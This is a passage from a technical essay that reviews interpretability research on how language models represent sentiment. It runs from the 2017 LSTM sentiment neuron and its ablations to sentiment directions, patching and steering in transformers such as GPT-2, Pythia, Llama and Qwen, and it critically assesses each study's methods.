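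"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" offers several explanations for this ceiling. Amazon reviews rarely discuss hospitality or atmosphere, so training on them does little to make a network sensitive to either. A model that processes text byte by byte may also focus on the last few sentences of a long review. Finally, a linear classifier on frozen features eventually stops improving with more labeled examples.

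Chada obtained about 93.67% accuracy on Yelp by classifying a review as favourable whenever unit 2388 was above zero, and 94.86% with a classifier trained on all the units. He describes the first result as needing no labelled data, but this is true only of the cut-off, since finding the right unit among 4,096 required labels. In his examples, the unit responded to sarcasm as if it were sincere and to praise for a rival restaurant as if it were praise for the one under review, so it seems to follow the tone of the wording more closely than the reviewer's verdict.

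The model was weaker on text other than reviews. On SICK, a test of how closely two sentences are related in meaning, its scores had a correlation of 0.792 with human judgements, compared with 0.858 for one of the encoders trained on books. Many SICK sentences describe pictures or videos, for example a sea turtle hunting for fish, and product reviews rarely do. On a test of opinion polarity, the model scored 88.5%, compared with 93.3% for the best supervised system. It set a record of 91.4% on a collection of customer reviews, but those came from Amazon and almost certainly overlapped with the training text.

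These results fit the incentive claim quite well, since the network learned the features that help predict Amazon reviews and neglected others. Radford and colleagues thought a network trained on novels would not learn the sentiment of reviews, but they didn't train one to check.

### Deleting the neuron from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, put the claim about a single number to a direct test. Working at Kira Systems, a company in Toronto, they took the released weights and trained three classifiers on each of four datasets. One had all 4,096 units as inputs, one had every unit except the sentiment neuron, and one had only the sentiment neuron. These are the percentages that each classified correctly:

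| Inputs to the classifier | Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes sentences | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron deleted | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on the treebank accuracy rose. So the other units hold nearly all the sentiment information that a linear classifier can extract. The 2017 IMDB result showed that those units add little when the classifier already has the neuron. Together, these results show that the network stores much of the same information at least twice.

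Donnelly and Roegiest also say that the neuron sometimes hinders classification, but their evidence is weak. Deleting it raised accuracy by 0.11 points, which is two sentences in the treebank's test set of fewer than 2,000. They also deleted each of the 4,096 units in turn, and the best resulting classifier reached 92.15%, about seven sentences above the original. With that many deletions to choose from, chance alone would probably produce a gain at least this large.

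The last row of the table shows that "almost all" depends on the dataset. The classifier with only the neuron made 11% more errors on IMDB than the one with all the units, and 39% more on the treebank. The treebank's single sentences contain less evidence than a full review, and subtler phrasing matters more, so the other units may supply information there that the neuron lacks. The 2017 paper compared the neuron with all the units only on IMDB, where the neuron looks best.

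Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron only from the classifier's inputs, so the second row doesn't show whether the language model can do without it. They then retrained the classifier, which could shift its weights to other units. The language model still used the neuron while processing every sentence. In an LSTM, the previous hidden state feeds into the update of every unit, so the neuron could have passed sentiment on to hundreds of others before the classifier received their values. Some of those units may carry sentiment information only because of the neuron. Testing this would require removing the neuron inside the language model, running the model on the text again, and training a new classifier on the remaining units.

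### A hundred neurons against one

Donnelly and Roegiest next drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and used the treebank to train a classifier on each set. Most of these classifiers outperformed the sentiment neuron, which fell in the lower tail of the distribution of scores. Only about 24 of the sets would have included the neuron by chance, so its presence can't explain why most classifiers did better.

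However, the comparison isn't like for like, because a hundred weak signals can easily outperform one strong signal. If 100 units each predicted sentiment independently with 60% accuracy, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. Real units carry a good deal of overlapping information, so the gain is smaller, but a classifier with 100 weights still has a large advantage over a classifier with one. The experiment does show that sentiment is spread widely through the network. Whether the neuron is exceptional depends on how it compares with other single units. Donnelly and Roegiest also tested these and found that a few came close to it, while many were poor predictors.

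They also deleted units from the classifier, starting with the highest-weighted, and found that the last 100 or so still matched the neuron. This could mean that even the units with the least influence on the classifier hold plenty of information about sentiment, but that depends on how they ordered the units, which they don't specify. If they ranked large negative weights below zero, the last hundred would include some of the most informative units in the network, those whose values rise when a review is unfavourable.

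### The effect of adding "Wonderful"

When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the treebank, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. About half of the sentences are favourable, so the classifier was now labelling nearly all of them favourable. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered accuracy to 72.16%. One extra word barely affected accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten copies of "Wonderful" lowered it to 50.30%.

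To remedy this, they averaged each unit's value over the whole text instead of taking its value at the end. Classifiers trained on these averages scored about 89% on the treebank with either word added. Compared with classifiers trained on the end values, these classifiers were less accurate on the three collections of short texts when the sentences were unaltered, and slightly more accurate on IMDB.

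This test used the final state of all 4,096 units, so it doesn't show whether the neuron is special. The result is consistent with a model that tracks local tone to predict the next few words, since someone who has just written "Wonderful" will probably stay positive. A classifier that uses only the final hidden state is therefore biased towards whatever came last.

### Why one unit might stand out

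Prediction loss alone doesn't favour storing sentiment in a single neuron, so something else must explain why the model did. Radford and colleagues guess, in a single sentence, that the LSTM's unit-by-unit gates are responsible, which seems plausible.

In the earlier invented network, sentiment is the sum of neurons A and B, and a favourable review gives A = 3 and B = −1. Suppose the difference A − B records something short-lived, such as whether the text is inside a quotation. When the quotation ends, the network should set the difference to 0 and keep the sum at 2, so it must move from (3, −1) to (1, 1). A gate that controls how much of its value a unit keeps can only multiply that value by a number between 0 and 1, so it can shrink B towards 0 but can't change it to 1.

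If each feature has its own unit, with C = 2 holding the sentiment and D = 4 holding the quotation, the network can keep C with a gate at 1 and clear D with a gate at 0. Features that have to last for different lengths of time are therefore easier to manage in separate units. When features share units, the network can still compute corrected values from the old hidden state and write them in as new content, but it has to do so accurately every time. Gates would make single-unit features more likely, but not inevitable.

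There's some evidence that the memory cell matters. *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (2018) reports that removing an LSTM's memory cell, where the gates preserve each unit's value, drastically reduced performance, while removing the ordinary recurrent connection that computes new content from the old hidden state made little or no difference. Much of what an LSTM does is apparently to keep a weighted running total for each unit, which is a natural way to estimate a review's tone.

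LSTMs also store other features in single units. Radford and colleagues cite earlier work that found units tracking the position within a line and whether the text was inside a quotation, and they describe their neuron as a scaled-up example of the same thing. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) describes units that store whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Their gates let this information in at the subject and stop other nouns from overwriting it before the verb.

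None of this tests the suggestion directly, which would require comparing LSTMs with otherwise similar networks whose gates act on mixtures of units. A transformer's residual stream has no LSTM-style gates, so the argument gives no reason to expect a single sentiment neuron there.

### Further training runs

In the later version of their paper, Radford and colleagues checked whether the sentiment neuron was an accident of one training run. They trained a second network with the same settings except for how they parameterised the weights. Its best single unit scored 92.42% on IMDB, almost the same as the original's 92.30%.

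A team at NVIDIA independently reproduced the experiment. In the notes to its code, *sentiment discovery*, the team reports that one strongly predictive neuron emerges early in training. In their example, neuron 1285 scored 86.71% on the treebank on its own, compared with 91.27% for a classifier that had access to all the units and used 107 of them. This gap is wider than the one Donnelly and Roegiest found with OpenAI's weights, so the single neuron was less dominant in NVIDIA's model.

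In some of NVIDIA's runs the neuron's value rose with favourable text, and in others with unfavourable text. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the network and also got a neuron with the opposite polarity to OpenAI's. We should expect both signs, because every prediction stays the same if we reverse the sign of a unit's stored value, along with the weights that write new content into it and the weights that read from it. Training also doesn't favour position 2388 over position 1285, because the units are interchangeable at the start.

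The neuron appeared again in these runs, each from a new random start, so it is not a fluke. But the runs all used the same architecture, hidden-state size and corpus, so they can't show whether it would appear with different text or a different design.

NVIDIA's work also produced something closer to a test of the incentive claim. Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, trained the same kind of network many times to find out how to speed up training, and some of their settings worked badly. For each run they reported the prediction loss on Amazon reviews and the accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained on all the units. These runs, a selection across the range, each made one pass over the reviews:

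| Loss (bits per character) | Treebank accuracy (%) | IMDB accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.476 | 65.4 | 67.3 |
| 1.380 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| 1.280 | 79.4 | 77.6 |
| 1.254 | 85.1 | 86.4 |
| 1.218 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| 1.162 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| 1.110 | 89.0 | 92.1 |

Sentiment becomes easier to read from the network as the loss falls, which is what the incentive claim predicts. Most of the improvement comes before the loss reaches about 1.2 bits, and accuracy rises slowly after that. A larger network with 8,192 units reached a loss of 1.038 bits and 93.8% accuracy on the treebank.

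The table has limits as evidence. A network that trained badly is probably worse at everything, so its poor grasp of sentiment may not be what raised its loss. Some of the 65.4% in the first row may not come from training, since even an untrained network retains some information about the words it reads. Among the good runs, lower loss doesn't reliably mean better sentiment classification. After nearly three passes over the data, one of the networks that Puri and colleagues trained reached 1.090 bits and scored 90.6% on the treebank, while OpenAI's original had a higher loss of 1.12 bits but scored nearly 92%. If sentiment accounts for only about 1% of the total loss, other differences between networks can easily outweigh its effect.

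### Do interpretable neurons matter more than others?

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) found that a unit's selectivity, meaning how strongly it responds to one class of input over the others, was a poor predictor of how much performance suffered without it. A neuron that tracks something people have a word for may therefore be no more important to the network than other neurons. They also found that networks which had memorised their training data relied more on single units than networks which generalised well.

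DeepMind (2018) applied the lesson to "cat neurons" in image networks and named sentiment neurons as another example of the units researchers had been emphasising. Donnelly and Roegiest also say their results agree with those of Morcos and colleagues. The agreement is only loose, because Morcos and colleagues damaged the network and measured its performance on the task it was trained for, while Donnelly and Roegiest left the network undamaged and measured a separate classifier. Donnelly and Roegiest also mention that reliance on interpretable neurons may be a sign of overfitting, but memorisation seems an unlikely explanation for the sentiment neuron, because the network saw each review only once and the neuron works on film reviews from a different website.

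The finding about importance could still hold for some kinds of network and fail for others. In October 2020, Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* described adding a term to the training objective of image classifiers that either encouraged or discouraged selective neurons. Discouraging them improved test accuracy by over 2 percent in one case, and encouraging them quickly made it worse. At least for images, a network can perform as well or better when its features are less separated into single neurons. If the same is true of language, a sentiment neuron is convenient for researchers but not necessary for prediction.

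However, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) ranked a language model's neurons by how closely they correlated with neurons in other, separately trained models. Erasing the top-ranked neurons raised perplexity significantly more than erasing the bottom-ranked ones, so neurons that recur across models seem to matter more to prediction than neurons peculiar to one model. The sentiment neuron appeared in several separate runs, so it may be one of these more important neurons, though this study did not examine it.

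### What would prediction lose without the neuron?

Radford and colleagues measured how well the neuron classifies reviews and tested whether it can steer generated text. Donnelly and Roegiest measured how well a classifier performs without it. Neither study removed the neuron from the language model and measured how much prediction loss rose, which is what the argument about incentives is about.

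A simple experiment would be to fix the neuron at its average value at every byte while the model reads held-out reviews, then compare the loss with that of the intact model. In a similar experiment on a different feature, the study of singular and plural units set each unit of an LSTM to zero, one at a time, and tested whether the model still predicted verbs that agreed with their subjects. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) includes the necessary control. It ablated groups of nine and ten units, out of 650, and compared the change in the probability of the correct next word with the change from ablating the same number of random units.

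Holding the sentiment neuron fixed would probably increase the loss only slightly. In the rough calculation for a review with ten opinion words, tracking sentiment saved 4.3 bits per review, or about 0.009 bits per byte. But the loss of a given model on a given text can be measured very precisely, and Radford and colleagues set aside two parts of the corpus for checking, each with about 82,000 reviews. If the neuron helps the model predict text by tracking sentiment, the extra loss should fall mainly on opinion words and exceed the extra loss from holding a typical unit fixed.

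A clear rise in loss would show that this network uses this neuron to predict. But it would overstate how much prediction depends on the neuron, because the rest of the network was trained with the neuron present. A network that never had such a unit might have stored the same information elsewhere and reached the same loss. If the loss hardly changed, we would still need to determine whether other units compensate for the neuron or the model makes little use of sentiment on ordinary text, even though forcing the neuron to an extreme changes the model's output.

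## Where do transformers hold sentiment, and do they use it?

A transformer has a residual stream at every token position and no gates that favour single units, so researchers looking for sentiment have to find both a direction in the residual stream and the tokens at which it carries sentiment. Finding that direction does not show that the model uses it.

Tigges and colleagues (2023) studied where transformers hold sentiment and whether they use it. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) added more models and a test on longer reviews. Most of their experiments use GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, and Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Both were trained only to predict the next token, so anything they learned about sentiment came from prediction.

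### Five ways to find a direction

Tigges and colleagues built short artificial reviews from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb were either both favourable, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both unfavourable, such as "horrible" and "hated". Tigges and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the adjective and derived a direction from these activations in five ways:

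- **Mean difference** subtracts one group's average activation from the other's, as in the invented network of neurons A and B.
- **Logistic regression** uses the weights of a trained probe as the direction.
- **K-means** sorts the activations into two clusters without using labels, then takes the direction from one cluster's centre to the other's.
- **Principal component analysis (PCA)**, also without labels, takes the direction along which the activations vary most.
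- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** adjusts a direction until swapping values along it, between favourable and unfavourable reviews, changes the model's answers as much as possible.

Tigges and colleagues compared the sentiment directions found by the five methods using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the similarities ranged from 0.73 (between DAS and k-means) to 0.99 (between mean difference and logistic regression). A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.024 with any of the five directions. They conclude that the methods all give noisy approximations of the same direction.

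Some of this agreement follows from the methods themselves, because mean difference and logistic regression use the same labels, and k-means must be close to the mean difference if its two clusters match those labels. The agreement is also weaker in some other models. In StableLM 3B, Tigges and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.30 between the DAS and k-means directions, an angle of about 73 degrees. That similarity is still far higher than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it is hard to call them the same direction.

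K-means and PCA succeeded without labels, which means that sentiment is the main way the model's activations for these adjectives differ. A k-means direction computed from 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable adjectives also worked on ordinary web text. Tigges and colleagues had GPT-4 label the tokens with the most extreme values along each direction. The directions' classifications matched GPT-4's labels for 78% to 89% of these tokens, depending on the method used to find the direction. Tokens in the middle of the range were mostly neutral.

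### Negation

A direction that only separated positive words from negative ones would often mislead a model, because a sentence like "I don't like you" contains the positive word "like". To test whether the sentiment direction accounts for negation, Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 short examples with negations and tracked the negated word through the layers of GPT-2 small.

In "You never fail", the word "fail" starts with a negative value along the sentiment direction, but the value is positive by the tenth layer. In "I don't like you", the value at "like" changes from positive to negative. The sign flipped in all 27 examples with the logistic-regression direction, in 26 each with DAS and k-means, in 24 with mean difference and in 21 with PCA.

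The model therefore revises a word's sentiment based on the words before it, and records the revised value along roughly the same direction. This makes it more plausible that the direction helps prediction. But the test, like a probe, only reads values from the model, so it doesn't show that the model uses them.

### Swapping one value between two reviews

Directional patching tests whether a model uses its representation of sentiment. In the invented network from earlier, where sentiment is A + B, the first unfavourable review has the activations (−3, 1) and the first favourable one has (3, −1). Patching along the sentiment direction changes the unfavourable review's activations to (−1, 3). This raises their sum from −2 to 2, the favourable review's value, and leaves A − B at −4. If the model then continues the text favourably, the change in the sum must be responsible, because nothing else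 about the activations has changed.

Tigges and colleagues did this in Pythia-1.4b with directions from the artificial reviews, then tried the same directions on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept the treebank phrases that the model already classified correctly, and paired phrases with the same number of tokens. Each prompt ended with "Review Sentiment:", and they compared the model's scores for "Positive" and "Negative". The table gives the percentage of cases in which patching at a single layer reversed the model's preference:

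| Direction | Artificial reviews | Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Logistic regression | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean difference | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| K-means | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| PCA | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.6 |

All five directions had far more effect than a random one, even on real reviews that weren't used to find them. So Pythia uses information along these directions when it answers. The figures are for whichever layer gave the best result, which overstates the effect somewhat, but choosing the best layer barely raised the figure for the random direction.

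Patching transferred best to the treebank in layers near the middle of the network. If the direction only recorded which words are favourable, the first layer should have done about as well. Tigges and colleagues speculate that the model forms more abstract concepts in the middle layers.

### When a patch works for the wrong reason

The gap between 53.5% and 17% may exist because DAS is the only one of the five methods that optimises for an effect on the model's answers. This may help it find the direction the model uses, which the other methods partly miss. But the same optimisation can also find directions that the model doesn't normally use.

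Suppose a model has two neurons, P and Q. P is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, but the later layers ignore it. Q is 0 for every review, but the later layers would respond strongly if it changed. This model doesn't use sentiment, yet patching along the direction P + Q changes its answer. Patching from a favourable review at (1, 0) into an unfavourable one at (−1, 0) changes P + Q from −1 to 1 and leaves P − Q at −1. The result is (0, 1), and the later layers respond to the change in Q.

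Ablating the direction P + Q is also misleading. It leaves Q at −0.5 for favourable reviews and 0.5 for unfavourable ones, so the later layers receive a false signal that was absent before the ablation.

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that DAS may overfit to a particular dataset and may push activations outside their normal range. As a check, they include simpler methods such as logistic regression. These don't optimise for an effect on the output, so they are much less likely to find something like P + Q. The directions they found still reversed the model's preference in 12% to 17% of treebank cases. This is good evidence that Pythia uses the sentiment direction, but it's less clear that the effect is as large as DAS suggests.

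Tigges and colleagues also let DAS search for a two- or three-dimensional space instead of a single direction. In Pythia-1.4b, this lowered the share of treebank preferences that patching reversed from 53.5% with one dimension to 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three. They interpret similar results in GPT-2 small as evidence that different tasks share a one-dimensional sentiment feature, but DAS may simply have overfit more with the extra dimensions.

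### How GPT-2 completes "This movie is"

A transformer's attention is split into heads, each with its own way of weighting the earlier tokens it takes information from. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each layer. Tigges and colleagues used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another, to find which heads matter for the artificial reviews. They measured how much each replacement changed the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probabilities for a favourable and an unfavourable next word.

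They found nine heads that together do most of the work. Here "7.1" means head 1 in layer 7:

1. At the second "movie", heads 7.1 and 7.5 attend to the adjective and the verb, and write sentiment information into the residual stream there. Head 6.4 does the same more weakly.
2. At the final "is", heads 10.1, 10.4 and 11.9 take sentiment directly from the adjective and the verb.
3. Also at "is", heads 8.5 and 9.10 take it from "movie", and head 9.2 takes it from both places.
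4. The six heads in steps 2 and 3 write what they find into the residual stream at "is", which makes a word like "great" or "terrible" more likely.

Since attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, the model can't store the verdict at the first "movie". The second "movie" comes after the adjective and verb, so the model can store a summary of the sentiment there, even though the word itself is neutral.

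In GPT-2, most of the sentiment information goes straight from the opinion words to the end of the prompt, and little passes through this summary at "movie". Replacing what heads 7.1 and 7.5 pass on through "movie" changed the logit difference by 7% and 4%, respectively.

Tigges and colleagues then swapped the circuit's activations at the adjective and verb. This completely reversed the model's preference in 97% of cases and reduced the logit difference by 75%. Swapping only the value along the sentiment direction reversed the preference in 58.3% of cases and reduced the logit difference by 54.8%. Measured by logit difference, that single direction accounts for nearly three-quarters of the circuit's effect, and the rest depends on something else in the activations.

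### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Summaries matter more in a harder task. Tigges and colleagues wrote short stories in which one character hates parties and another loves them. Both are invited to a gala, and the story ends with one character's name followed by "feels very". The model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous". An overall sentiment score for the story doesn't help, because the model has to track which character holds which attitude.

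Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model tested that could do this. The sentiment of "John hates parties" first moves to the comma after the phrase. Some attention heads attend mainly to that comma and write sentiment information at the later mention of "John" and at "feels". Other heads then read from those two positions to make the prediction at the end.

Tigges and colleagues measured how much sentiment information passes through punctuation by swapping "loves" and "hates" and patching the information that attention takes from selected tokens. They held the attention weights fixed so that the heads could not shift to other tokens. Patching the phrases but not the punctuation reduced the logit difference by 38%, patching only the commas and full stops reduced it by 37%, and patching everything reduced it by 75%. By this measure, about half the effect of "John hates parties" on the prediction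 passes through punctuation marks that carry no sentiment of their own.

The split varies a great deal between models. A fall of more than 100% means that the model's preference reversed:

| Model | Phrases only (%) | Punctuation only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −38 | −37 | −75 |
| Pythia-6.9b | −46 | −68 | −152 |
| Mistral-7b | −16 | −100 | −155 |
| Gemma-2b | −68 | −42 | −152 |
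| Gemma-7b | −42 | −52 | −120 |
| Qwen-1.8b | −71 | −72 | −181 |
| Qwen-7b | −32 | −36 | −145 |

All seven models store some sentiment at punctuation. Mistral-7b relies on it much more than on the original phrases, while Gemma-2b does the reverse. All seven can do the same task, so if next-token prediction favours this kind of storage, it evidently doesn't determine how much a model uses it. In Qwen-7b, the effects of patching each source separately add up to only −68%, less than half the effect of patching both together, so the model must be combining the two sources in a way these patches don't separate.

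The full stop after a preference such as "John loves parties" matters more, relative to the phrase itself, when more text follows. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after each preference, such as a remark about the character's red hat, and divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases. The ratio was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22, so the full stops mattered more than the phrases beyond about 20 tokens. They think summaries may become more important as models read longer texts, but they are extrapolating from a gap of a sentence or two. It's also unclear from the ratio alone whether the full stops gained influence or the phrases lost it.

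These models store sentiment at the comma, even though they could have looked back at the original phrase instead. The word after the comma is always "and", whether or not the character likes parties, so predicting it doesn't require knowing the sentiment.

### What the headline figures mean

Tigges and colleagues selected treebank sentences that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly when the prompt ended with "Review Sentiment:", so accuracy started at 100%. When they removed the DAS direction at every token in every layer, accuracy fell to 62%. Removing random directions changed it by less than one point.

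Guessing between two labels gives 50% accuracy, so accuracy could fall 50 points before reaching chance. Removing the direction lowered it by 38 points, which is the 76% in the 2023 abstract. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which is 36% of the 50 and nearly half of the 38.

The "nearly half" figure depends on using accuracy as the measure. Removing the direction everywhere reduced the logit difference by 71%, and removing it only at commas reduced it by 18%, so by that measure the commas account for about a quarter of the effect. Accuracy changes only when the model's preference switches from one label to the other, and a small change in the logit difference is enough to switch it when the model was nearly undecided.

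Tigges and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on DAS. They replaced the entire residual stream at each comma with the average for commas in the dataset. Accuracy fell by 19 points, almost the same as the 18 points from removing the sentiment direction there. So commas matter for this task, and most of what they contribute seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

The effect also holds for longer texts. Tigges and colleagues took 2,000 IMDB reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly and removed the direction at every token. Accuracy fell from 100% to 57%.

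Both 62% and 57% are still a little above chance. Some sentiment information probably lies along other directions. The model may also compensate for the ablation through self-repair, in which later components change their output and make up for part of what was removed. If so, the ablation understates how much the intact model relies on the direction. Tigges and colleagues list this among their limitations.

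They also doubt that they have found a single basic feature. They suspect that the direction could split into several more specific sentiment features, and that they may have found only what those have in common. Describing sentiment as one direction from negative to positive is also partly a choice, because they found a second direction for emotionally charged words of either kind. Adding the sentiment direction to this second one gives a direction for positive words, and subtracting it gives one for negative words, so the same activations can be described as one two-sided feature or two one-sided ones. They also say that small datasets and many possible settings and measures create a constant risk of tuning an experiment until it gives the hoped-for result.

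### Prompts that ask for a verdict

The prompts in these experiments all make the next token depend on sentiment. Some reviews end with "Review Sentiment:", so the next token is a sentiment label, which a model can hardly predict well without using sentiment. The artificial reviews lead up to a verdict, and the gala stories stop where a feeling has to come next. The experiments show that GPT-2 and Pythia can use a sentiment direction on these prompts. They don't measure how often the models use it in ordinary text, or by how many bits it reduces the loss.

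Tigges and colleagues did not measure how much prediction loss on ordinary reviews rises when the sentiment direction is removed, and the same test is missing for the 2017 neuron. Their ablations measured the effect on classification, and they used web text only to check which tokens have extreme values along the direction.

The result is still relevant to the claim because nobody trained Pythia to answer "Review Sentiment:". The direction must have existed before anyone asked for a verdict, and only next-token prediction could have produced it. The ablations can't show whether the model might have learned it from the relatively few training texts that end in a rating or summary, or from the wording of millions of opinionated sentences.

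### Removing a direction from a classifier's input

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, August 2026) reports ablations in newer models. To find the sentiment direction without sentiment labels, Radwan averaged the activations from about 50 short passages in each of nine categories (anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, joy, inspiration, tenderness and neutral), then took the direction along which the nine averages vary most.

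In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this direction ranks a random favourable treebank sentence above a random unfavourable one 77.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. So a direction based on emotions captures most of the sentiment that a supervised probe can detect. The method still uses some labels, because Radwan chose the layer for each model by testing the direction on labelled treebank sentences.

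He then removed the direction from every layer and token, and did the same with three random directions per model. These are the accuracies on treebank sentences:

| Model | Intact (%) | Direction removed (%) | Drop (points) | Average drop, random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.96 | 82.45 | 5.5 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.40 | 68.58 | 15.8 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.61 | 50.46 | 37.2 | 0.08 |

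Radwan's experiment resembles the one on Pythia, but it measures the accuracy of a separate classifier rather than the language model's own answers. He trained a logistic-regression classifier on activations from the intact model, then tested it on activations from the ablated one. Like Donnelly and Roegiest's deletion of the neuron from a classifier's inputs, this can't show whether the language model uses the direction. It mainly shows that the sentiment information a probe detects lies partly along that direction.

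Qwen3-8B's score of 50.46% after Radwan's ablation may not show that the sentiment information is gone. Suppose a classifier adds two features and calls a review favourable if the total is above 11. The first feature is 12 for favourable reviews and 10 for unfavourable ones, and the second is 1 and −1, so the totals are 13 and 9. Radwan's method removes the first feature by setting it to zero, which leaves totals of 1 and −1. The classifier then calls every review unfavourable and scores 50% on a balanced set, although the second feature still separates the reviews perfectly. The same problem could explain Qwen3-8B's score. Retraining the classifier on the ablated activations would settle the question, as would setting the direction to its average instead of zero.

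Radwan's steering results also suggest caution. He added multiples of the direction to the models' activations and measured the sentiment of what they wrote. The multiple used was moderately correlated with sentiment in Llama and Mistral models (0.32 to 0.45), but essentially uncorrelated in Qwen and Gemma. Qwen3-8B thus had the largest drop in the ablation table but did not respond to steering. This would happen if the direction matters a lot to the classifier and little to the model, but it could also happen if the added amounts were too small for Qwen.

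Radwan limits his causal claim to the effect on the classifier, and says he hasn't shown that the direction is the only cause of sentiment classification. That is a reasonable reading of the ablation, but in his abstract he goes further and calls the direction "mechanistically active".

### Sensitivity and normal use

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a November 2026 workshop, examines whether emotion directions play a part in sentiment classification. Other researchers had found that such directions affect the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude. Khan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct whether a text was positive or negative, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the two labels.

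They derived eight directions from 7,417 texts that people had labelled as joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear or disgust. Each direction runs from the average of seven emotions to the eighth, so the eight directions span only seven dimensions. A probe given only a text's values along these directions classified tweets with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger one, about three points below probes given the full activations. The space these directions span also contained roughly half of a sentiment direction that Khan and colleagues found separately, using labelled examples.

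Removing all seven dimensions at one layer lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger. On treebank sentences, accuracy fell by 1.50 and 4.17 points, respectively. Removing seven random dimensions lowered accuracy on tweets by less than a point.

This comparison is uneven because real activations barely extend along the random dimensions. In the larger model, removing the emotion dimensions deleted 8.10% of the activations' energy (their squared length), while removing random ones deleted only 0.35%. Part of the damage could therefore come from making a bigger change. The same problem affects any ablation that uses random directions as a control, including the Pythia ablations and Radwan's.

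Khan and colleagues controlled for this by scaling down the emotion removal until it changed the activations by the same amount as the random removal. On tweets, it then lowered performance by 2.39 points more than random removal did in the smaller model and 1.10 more in the larger. On treebank sentences, the extra drop was 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically reliable after they corrected for eight comparisons. The tweet result for the larger model is borderline, since it passed one such correction but failed a stricter one.

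The correction probably overcompensates. Energy grows with the square of the change, so matching it means removing only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger. Values shrink to about 60% or 80% of their original size but keep their sign, so a model that relied entirely on these dimensions could still answer most questions correctly. The drop of 9 points on tweets may overestimate the models' reliance on these dimensions, and the drop of 1 or 2 points almost certainly underestimates it.

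These effects might also be smaller than those in Pythia because Khan and colleagues intervened at one layer, and only at the tokens of the text itself. If the model had already copied its estimate of the sentiment to the tokens that follow the text, that copy would have survived.

In Khan and colleagues' steering experiments, adding a cleaned-up version of the emotion-based direction, from the negative emotions to the positive ones, shifted the models' answers more than any of 50 random directions did. But they say that such effects demonstrate "behavioral sensitivity", not that the model normally relies on the directions. Similarly, pushing neuron Q in the earlier example changes the answer every time, but the neuron never varies on ordinary text, so the model can't be using it to distinguish one review from another.

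The same limit applies to the earlier steering of the 2017 sentiment neuron and to a test by Tigges and colleagues. They added increasingly negative amounts of the sentiment direction to GPT-2's activations while the model continued a glowing film review, and the completions became steadily more hostile but remained coherent. This is good evidence that the later layers respond to the direction, but the ablations and the patches with ordinary values are better evidence of how the model normally uses it.

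The newer experiments are also less direct evidence about the effects of next-token prediction than the older ones. Unlike GPT-2 and Pythia, the Llama model and both Qwen2.5 models were further trained to follow instructions, which may have strengthened whatever they use to answer questions about sentiment.

### Do single neurons matter again?

A transformer also has neurons in a stricter sense than the coordinates of its residual stream. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. The MLP expands the residual stream into a larger set of neurons, applies a non-linear function to each one, combines the results, and adds the output back to the stream.

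The MLP applies its activation function to each neuron separately, so mixing two neurons beforehand would change the result. This gives single neurons a special role, much as the gates do in an LSTM. The MLP then combines the neurons into its output, where single coordinates have no such role, as in the rest of the residual stream.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up on neurons partly because they examined the output instead of the neurons. They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are" rather than "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set each of the others to its average value.

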